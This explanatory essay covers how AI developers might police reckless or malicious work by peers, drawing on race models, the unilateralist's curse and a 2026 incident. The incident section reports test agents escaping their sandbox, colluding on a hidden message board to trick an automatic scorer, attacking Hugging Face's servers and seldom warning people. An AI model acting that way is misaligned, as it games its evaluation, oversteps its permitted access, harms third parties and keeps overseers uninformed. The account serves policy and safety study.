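# How the AI community can restrain reckless or malicious AI development by its own members

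## The AI community and the behaviour it would have to police

Self-policing in artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by people who build AI to detect, judge and sanction one another's conduct without a court or a regulator. It is needed because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same system can serve good and bad ends. A model that helps a bank's engineers find flaws in its software will also help a thief find them. Other AI developers are often the first who can recognise such a danger because they know the technology, read the papers and sometimes own the servers that host a dangerous model. Stopping it is harder because they have few of the powers that older professions use to discipline their members.

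### A community without a licence

The AI community consists of the people and organisations that build, publish, host or evaluate AI systems. It includes university researchers and the conferences that accept their papers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Platforms such as Hugging Face store and share models and datasets, and evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, test what models can do. The community has no membership list, and it includes anyone who modifies a downloaded model, even someone working at home who has never met another developer.

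Doctors need a licence and lawyers need admission to the bar, and a board or court can revoke either and so bar the person from practising. AI developers generally need no such permission, so there is none to revoke. They also have no common employer, so a researcher dismissed by one company can join a rival the next month or found a new company. And no disciplinary body can make rulings that bind everyone in the field. A conference can reject a paper, a platform can remove a model and a company can close a customer's account, but none of these decisions binds other organisations. Medical boards usually draw their power from statute, though, so doctors who discipline other doctors are backed by the state.

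That backing separates government regulation from self-policing. A regulator can fine a company that never agreed to the rule, while members of a community can only withhold what they control, such as access, employment, cooperation or their good opinion. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarises a literature review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, sorts the proposed remedies for conflicts between individual and common interest into government regulation, private markets and "community self-organization". De Neufville finds none of them sufficient across the whole range of problems and suggests a mix. Self-policing is the difficult part of community self-organisation. Developers who settle on a common software platform also organise themselves, but their interests mostly align, so few have a reason to cheat. Policing matters when a member gains by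 breaking the rule, as when companies race one another.

Self-policing also differs from making one's own models safe. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for help with making a poison is doing safety engineering. A second company is policing if it examines that model, finds that it still helps, and stops supplying the first company until the model refuses. A developer may take great care over its own products yet never object to another developer's recklessness.

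In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early statement that researchers have a duty to help prevent misuse. They asked researchers and engineers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and to contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. They also wanted the field to learn from computer security, where researchers have long had customs for reporting a vulnerability without handing it to attackers, and to explore assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern. To promote a "culture of responsibility", they listed education, ethical statements, standards, norms and expectations. None of these is a penalty, so a careless researcher can ignore the duty they described.

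### Malice and recklessness

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They left out dangers that arise among actors who mean no harm, including a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, though they called these dangers real and urgent.

Much of what they left out is reckless development: building, testing or releasing AI with less care than the danger to others warrants, without intending harm. This is a harder charge to make than malice, because somebody must first say how much care the danger warranted. It also covers two quite different people. One underrates the danger. The other sees it well enough and goes ahead anyway, because a competitor is close behind or investors expect a launch. (Lawyers would usually call the first negligent and keep "reckless" for the second.)

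These different kinds of developer call for different remedies. A developer who underrates a danger may stop when a colleague demonstrates it. One who already knows the danger needs some assurance that he won't lose the market by waiting. A demonstration may even be useful to a malicious actor, for example by showing him that a tool works well for extortion. Public criticism hurts a researcher who wants to publish, hire and be invited to events, but it has no effect on a criminal working under a false name.

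Refusal of service has roughly the opposite pattern. It can hamper a criminal who depends on somebody else's model, at least until he finds a substitute, but it does much less to a frontier developer because the developer owns its model.

Measures against malicious use can also obstruct legitimate users. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. No usage policy had restrained the attacker. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and one incident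 would be weak grounds for doing so. The incident does show that a filter that checks only the content of a request cannot distinguish an attacker from someone investigating an attack.

### Noticing, judging and imposing a cost

Policing involves three tasks: noticing conduct, judging it against a shared standard, and sanctioning whoever falls short. Sanctions can range from public criticism to loss of access or a fine. A community may manage one of these tasks and fail at the next.

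Suppose a researcher publishes a program that imitates a person's voice from a short recording, and fraudsters use it. Unlike the fraudsters, the researcher is not malicious, but whether he was reckless depends on what he could foresee and what he did about it. He could have foreseen the fraud, since Brundage and colleagues named impersonation by synthetic speech as a coming form of attack in 2018. That alone does not make him reckless. The same program may restore a voice to patients who have lost theirs, and he may have warned banks before publishing or withheld the most convincing version. Colleagues will weigh these considerations differently. Any sanction they agree on will apply to him but not to the fraudsters, who already have the program.

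A safety report describes a developer's tests for dangerous behaviour and their results. If a company releases a model without one, anyone can notice. Judging the omission is harder, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company ran no tests, ran them and disliked the results, or ran them properly and has not finished the report. They can tell whether the company broke a promise or departed from an accepted custom, but only if such a promise or custom exists. A community that wants to punish the omission therefore has to agree beforehand that a report is due, and on what date.

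A developer who releases open weights in good faith poses a different problem. Suppose she tests the model, finds nothing alarming and publishes it, and a stranger later removes its safeguards and uses it to write malicious software. She intended no harm, and if her tests were adequate for the danger, she was not reckless either. The community then has no offender among its members, unless the stranger counts as one. If her tests were too weak, she was reckless, and sanctioning her might make the next developer more careful. But a sanction cannot recall the copies already released, so any useful judgement about this model had to be made before its release.

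### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a harder test than any of these because it happened and nobody intended it. OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses when they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion peaked from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring. It disclosed the incident on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but still did not know whose model was responsible. The company could say only that it might be a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses imply an attacker who meant harm. To Hugging Face the intrusion looked just like a crime, although it came from another company's failed experiment.

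The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI began the investigation that led to its own agents only on 19 July, after an internal alert about unusual activity. It made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

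People inside OpenAI had noticed earlier signs, but the knowledge did not reach those who could have acted on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant.

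OpenAI then asked two outside organisations to investigate: METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had never released.

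The investigators also corrected Hugging Face's initial inference that the agents attacked to get the test's answers. They found from the transcripts that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators found few attempts to deceive people and no agent that warned a person. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that at most six agents considered giving a warning.

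These findings about the agents' behaviour are solid, and they come from investigators who took no payment from OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. The investigators made no finding on whether OpenAI had been careless. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt makes clear that it excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage to security and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. METR has since argued for deeper access in such cases. According to the news site The Decoder, this includes running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

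The incident was not malicious under the 2018 definition, which requires a person or organisation that aims to undermine someone's security. There is a fair amount of evidence that it was reckless. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In OpenAI's defence, testers reduce safeguards on purpose to learn what a model can do without them. But a laboratory that removes safeguards has more reason to monitor the test environment closely, and Forlini reads the report as an admission that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

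California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, goes further. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the terms used above, he alleges that OpenAI saw the danger and accepted it. The published record is at least as consistent with OpenAI having underrated the danger, and no court has yet tested his claim.

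NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed said that their own systems broke into places they should not have. OpenAI's defence is weak, since a whole industry can be careless at once. But the shared problem makes self-policing harder, because companies with the same fault are badly placed to condemn it in one another.

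OpenAI imposed one consequence on itself by pausing part of its work, but the formal penalties it now faces would come from the state. California is seeking an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 against each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told state investigators of more than 80. If those figures are right, other developers could not judge most of the incidents because they had never heard of them.

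## Why careful developers are pulled into a race

A developer may know that a danger is real, wish the whole field would slow down, and still speed up. Economists call this a collective-action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines it as a situation in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time, and they were concerned that developers would defect by spending less on safety in order to finish sooner.

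Some traps of this kind are better left alone. In a price war, the sellers would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but their customers gain, and competition law forbids the sellers from agreeing to end it. A race in which developers cut back on safety is different because it may harm people who buy nothing from them.

De Neufville and Baum's review links the difficulty of such situations to the kind of good at stake. Interests are easiest to align over a good that its owner can restrict to those who pay and that does not run out with use, such as a software subscription. Nobody can restrict protection from a shared disaster, so a lab that races still benefits from whatever safety its rivals' caution provides. The review also distinguishes cases that depend on one actor's effort from cases that need many actors to contribute. A race is the second kind, because one lab's restraint does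 not stop the others.

### Two labs and a prize of 10

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $10 billion, and each can work carefully or fast. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, so each lab's expected prize is $5 billion. If only one works fast, it wins nine times in ten, so its expected prize is $9 billion and the careful lab's is $1 billion. Each lab that works fast also adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would cost both labs $50 billion each, which lowers each lab's expected payoff by $2 billion.

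When both developers are careful, each expects a payoff of 5. If only one goes fast, it expects 9 − 2 = 7 and its careful rival expects 1 − 2 = −1. If both go fast, the risk is 8 per cent and each expects 5 − 4 = 1.

| One lab's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 5 | −1 |
| Lab is fast | 7 | 1 |

A lab gains 2 by going fast whatever the other lab does: it gets 7 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of −1 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if both were careful. This happens even if both labs care about avoiding disaster. Each counts its own share of the risk correctly and leaves out only its rival's loss. When a lab speeds up, it takes 4 of expected prize from the other and exposes it to another 2 of expected harm.

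A penalty for going fast can change the outcome. If a fast lab incurs a penalty of size F with probability q, the expected penalty is qF, which deters going fast when it is greater than 2. For example, if q is 1/4, F must exceed 8.

A lab that does not believe in the disaster is harder to deter. It expects to gain 4 from speed, getting 9 instead of 5 against a careful rival and 5 instead of 1 against a fast one. To deter it, the expected penalty qF must exceed 4, so at the same one-in-four odds F must exceed 16, which is more than the prize. Appealing to the common interest won't move it either, because it expects 5 whether both labs are careful or both are fast. Such a lab may be sincere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

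### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early mathematical version of the argument. It models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

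A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety s slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, where e is enmity. With n teams, it also takes on extra risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety once µ reaches en. Danger therefore rises with more teams or more enmity and falls with a higher µ, because skill then counts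 for more than cutting corners.

A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak and takes care if it is strong. When all capabilities are public, the leader need only look at the runner-up. If the gap between them is Δ, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e (or at 1, if Δ/e is larger), which is as much care as it can take before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. For µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

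| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk because teams can better judge when a gamble is worth taking. A leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety precautions even if both are highly capable. A leader that knows only its own capability stays careful when it is strong, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. But when µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, and when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger.

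Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the safest case, since people knew their resources but had little idea how hard the task was. That case no longer describes companies that publish test scores with each release. In the model, each team also chooses only once, so no team can respond to what another has done.

### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of table, with letters for the payoffs, and derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is confidence that the other lab will cooperate too (trust). The other four are changes to the payoffs. With the numbers above, care becomes more attractive if the payoff rises above 5 for mutual care (shared upside) or above −1 for a lab that is careful alone (low exposure), or if it falls below 7 for exploiting a careful rival (low advantage) or below 1 for a general race (shared downside).

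Trust alone does not make a lab careful in the two-lab example, since a lab gains 2 by going fast even when it is certain that its rival will be careful. Trust would matter if large customers refused to deal with a lab that cut corners while a careful competitor was available, and this lowered the lab's payoff by 3. Going fast against a careful rival would then yield 4 instead of 7. A lab that was sure of its rival would be careful, since that yields 5. A lab that expected its rival to race would race too, since racing yields 1 and being careful yields −1. Being careful is the better choice when the chance that the rival will be careful is above two in three. If a lab's estimate is close to that threshold, a rumour that the other lab has dropped its tests could start a race that neither wants, and a believable sign of care could prevent one.

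Repetition also helps. If the labs face the same choice repeatedly, a lab that stops being careful gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later round, because the other lab stops being careful too. Restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-shot examples make the prospects for restraint look worse than they are.

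They also admit that real cooperation is less clear-cut than their table suggests. Companies can cooperate partially, and an agreement may be so vague that nobody can tell whether a company has broken it. A company may even defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the consequences of spending little on safety.

### Punishing everyone, or only those who promised

Another line of work assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best choice. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. A developer who works safely pays 1 per round and finishes the race in 100 rounds. Unsafe work costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. In each round, the two developers share a market benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. The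 first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split equally if they tie. A winner who has worked unsafely throughout has a fixed probability of suffering a setback and losing everything.

Because the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, the outcome depends on where the risk of a setback falls relative to two thresholds. Below 33 per cent (1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe development), two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones, and unsafe work spreads. Above 78 per cent (1 − 1/(3s)), two safe developers do better, and safe work becomes more common. The dilemma arises between these thresholds, where a population of safe developers would be better off but unsafe work still spreads.

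Punishment in this model slows an unsafe opponent and usually slows the punisher too. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had suggested that teams could punish an offender by refusing to share knowledge with it, or by spreading word of its conduct so that it could not recruit. They also mentioned cyber-attacks, which would be worse than much of the conduct being punished.

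Developers who punish all unsafe work reduce it in the dilemma zone. But when punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, they also suppress it in much of the low-risk zone, where the population would have gained from going faster. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. As a remedy, they propose letting two developers agree before the race to work safely. The agreement holds only if both accept, and only someone who breaks it is punished. A developer who would rather take risks can decline and race openly.

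With that option, open racers prevail where the risk is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common developers promise to work safely, do so, and punish anyone who breaks a promise made to them. They also race against anyone who declined to promise, so refusing gives no head start over them. At higher risks, developers who work safely without promising become the most common. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes instead, though a milder penalty leaves more unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

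The scheme depends on punishment slowing the punisher less than the offender. When it slows both equally, some developers who promise and then cheat survive in the population. The model also includes developers who keep their promises but leave punishment to others to avoid being slowed themselves, and if every developer did this, nobody would punish cheating.

The warning about over-regulation is a fair argument against punishing bold work whose risks stay with the developer, but it gives no reason to tolerate risks to outsiders. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the group's first version of the model, only the unsafe player bears the risk, and the 2021 version keeps that rule. A 30 per cent chance of a setback is acceptable in the model because only the developer who takes the risk suffers from it. The calculation would change if the setback were a break-in at another company. The model also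 treats developers in pairs, whereas among five frontier companies with conditional promises, one refusal might release the other four.

Evidence on how real people behave in such a race is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, the prize was 100, and only the winner, or both players in a tie, risked losing everything. Unsafe choices raised that risk to at most 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

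Players often chose the unsafe option, even when it could bring a 90 per cent risk. The results supported neither hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a 90 per cent risk did not behave measurably more safely than those facing a 60 per cent risk, and players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

A later analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people showed that the rival's last move mattered most. In the fullest version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Being behind, the effect named in the title, mattered less. Players who were behind were more likely to play unsafely, but whether that result was statistically significant depended on which other factors Fernández Domingos and Han included. The experiment supports the idea that people answer recklessness with recklessness. It does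 not test how people act when everyone would suffer from a disaster, since losers kept their earnings however unsafely they had played.

### How much winning matters

In the two-lab example, the dilemma disappears if a fast lab beats a careful one less than 70% of the time. Speed then adds less than 2 to the lab's expected prize, while the added risk still subtracts 2. Whether the labs face a dilemma therefore depends largely on how much finishing first is worth.

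Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be small or absent. A company that enters a market later can build on the pioneer's research, learn from the pioneer's customers and wait for the rules to settle. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that perhaps no one could keep the prize if several developers reach it at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery spread the technology. Companies may also compete to stay ahead in a race with no finishing line. This keeps the pressure on while they are close together, but it also gives them further rounds in which restraint can be rewarded.

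Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of the racing comes from the prize in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depended on speed, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12 per cent. Under a common limit on the computing power labs put into research, the figures are 69 months and 6 per cent.

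As in the two-lab example, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger to be worth the wait. Under the common rule, the month must lower the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3 per cent. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two labs, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

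These numbers are illustrative and deserve little weight as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The large share of the difference in risk attributed to the contest therefore partly results from Gan's assumptions. That share also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91 per cent if Gan removes the contest first, and 39 per cent if Gan first makes each lab count all the harm it does.

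In the model, requiring every lab to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 would lower the risk from 75 to only about 54 per cent, partly because the labs would race harder. A rule that requires more safety work without limiting speed therefore loses some of its benefit.

### Who bears a disaster

Shared danger might restrain labs without any policing. In the two-lab example, a lab would slow down if it stood to lose more than 100 (ten times the prize) in the disaster, because a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 cancels the gain of 4 from speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that labs keep racing however large the catastrophe, because it harms the winner and the loser equally and so does not affect the comparison between them.

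The disagreement is about what a lab achieves by holding back. In the two-lab example, a careful lab lowers the risk from 8 to 4 per cent when its rival is fast. In a winner-takes-all race, a lab that waits gives up the prize and is still exposed to whatever its rival releases. Both views can be right, but about different dangers. One company's care does some good against break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because each company that tests its agents carelessly adds its own chance of another. If the danger is a single AI that permanently escapes human control, one lab's care protects nobody when another lab goes ahead.

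*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that restraint between rivals is possible but depends on how great the danger is. In its model, two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's.

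If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between these two thresholds, either pattern can last. For example, if g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Self-policing has the most to offer in that middle range. Both firms would be better off if they kept pace with safety research, but neither can ensure this by slowing down alone, because the result depends on how the other responds. Gan likewise finds that when only one of three labs adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gains much less than it would under a common rule.

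The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the size of the hazard. A real firm that estimates the hazard to be below the lower limit will race while its rival waits for it to slow down.

### Watching rivals

A firm can respond to a rival speeding up only if it notices. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on release, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before the other reacts. In the middle range of danger, restraint holds only if the delay is shorter than some limit. Below that range, restraint fails however short the delay, and when the danger is great enough, restraint can survive any delay. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where stopping development removes all further risk, firms also take development further when their information about each other is out of date. When trust is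 low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. But in their model each team chooses once, so a team that learns how close its rival is can only use this to decide how much safety to give up. In the newer models firms can respond to each other, so a firm has less to gain by speeding up if it knows its rival will see. The effect also depends on what a lab learns. A lab is tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is nearly level, but finds it easier to keep running its safety tests when it learns that the rival is still running its own. It would be useful for labs to know about each other's safety tests without knowing how close the race is, but an inspector who checks a company's safety work will usually also learn how capable its models are.

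Real labs see little of each other's unreleased work, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Competition makes this worse because racing encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. In the two-lab example, secrecy lowers q, the chance that a fast lab is penalized. If q falls from one in four to one in ten, the penalty needed to deter a lab rises from 8 to 20. Deterring a lab that does not believe in the disaster would then take a penalty of 40.

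### Safety as a selling point

Askell and colleagues set out a more hopeful view, the standard economic case that care is profitable. Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one or refuse to buy the dangerous one, and a company that sells dangerous products loses its reputation and faces lawsuits and stricter rules. If care earned a lab an extra 3 in the two-lab example, the dilemma would vanish. Other industries in which speed is valuable, such as pharmaceuticals, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues add that people who run AI companies care about more than profit, and that treating them as if profit were all they cared about may help make that true.

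Law, regulation, liability and the market have made drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products, but AI companies face weaker pressure of this kind. Their customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the companies may not know either. Waiting for products to fail is a poor way to learn which ones are unsafe if a single failure could be catastrophic.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the commercial argument to a race model. With some probability, the public finds out that a developer has been working unsafely, and customers reject its product, so it gets none of the market benefit. This deters unsafe work less when the final prize is larger. In Han and colleagues' 2021 model, an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 2.4 per round from the market, while the prize, spread over the race, is worth 150 per round,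 so losing every customer along the way would hardly matter to the developer.

Even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for anyone's safety but their own. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Suppose the disaster in the two-lab example would also cause the public a loss of 1,000. Each fast lab then imposes an expected loss of 40 on people outside the contest to gain 2 for itself, and neither lab bears any of that loss. Customers have even less influence over a model in internal testing, because nobody is buying it yet.

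## Withholding research and models when one release is enough

A harmful release can happen without a race, even in a field where everybody cares only about the common good. Suppose ten research groups have each built the same model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Nine groups judge this correctly and keep the model private. The tenth thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and uploads it. Anyone can now copy the model, so the other nine groups' caution has achieved nothing.

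### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It arises when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on its own judgement. Suppose n actors each have an independent probability p of misjudging a harmful release as good. They all judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

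If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent with ten actors and over 99 per cent with a hundred. Keeping that chance to 10 per cent among a hundred actors would require each to err only about once in a thousand such decisions.

In this model, a harmful release can happen even if nobody is careless or biased towards publishing. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each actor is as likely to underestimate the value of a release as to overestimate it, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of that error, four actors give the release about an even chance of happening. The average of their four estimates would wrongly favour release only about 2 per cent of the time. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows. Auctions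 have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overrated the item.

One of their historical cases is the release of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. A more debatable case is the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism four governments kept secret until the late 1970s. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War.

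The formula probably overstates the danger in AI for any given p, because AI researchers read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, a hundred actors would be no more dangerous than one. But n is hard to count and grows as computing gets cheaper, and a group that decides not to publish can later change its mind.

### Deciding together

Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which helps when the optimist has missed a fact. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after a full briefing, and that sharing the information may itself be the step in dispute. For example, a researcher who circulates a dangerous method to ask whether it is dangerous has already begun to spread it.

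An actor can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone, by asking what the release is probably worth given that everyone else who could have made it has declined. In one worked example, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in any group of agents, when it affects only agents who take their own estimates at face value. That is correct, but few people choosing whether to upload a model know how many others face the same choice, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many could do the calculation.

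The most practical remedy in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is for actors to leave the decision to the group or to an institution, even if they still believe that a release is good. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, reduces the risk to that of a single actor, and a majority vote lowers it further. If eleven actors each err 5 per cent of the time and act alone, a harmful release happens 43 per cent of the time. A majority of them would approve it about six times in a million, but only if their errors are independent.

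In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines. AI conferences have since introduced ethics reviews, but an author can put a model online without going through one.

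It also matters who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to take the step vote, enthusiasts will be overrepresented, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means to do it. This is a problem for any agreement among frontier developers. Requiring everyone's consent is also risky. If each of the eleven actors had a veto and rejected good releases 5 per cent of the time, the group would block 43 per cent of them.

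The main objection to this deference is that it would have suppressed much that people were right to publish. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage, and that earlier societies were so hostile to independent action that the curse did some good by offsetting this hostility. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so it may have little of that hostility left to offset.

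The reply about memory is speculative, but the objection is weaker against withholding models than it seems. Ellsberg's colleagues were poor judges because the leak exposed the institution they served, and a vote that included the public might have gone his way. A group deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model is in Austin's position, because it is about to release something it cannot recall. So deference is a reasonable rule for dangerous tools that cannot be recalled, though it is a bad rule for evidence of misconduct.

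### GPT-2

The AI community's first prominent attempt at such restraint came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of a user's text, often coherently. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while its predecessor had 117 million. OpenAI published a scientific paper, some code and the smallest version of the model. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code, citing the danger of misleading news articles and fake or abusive posts.

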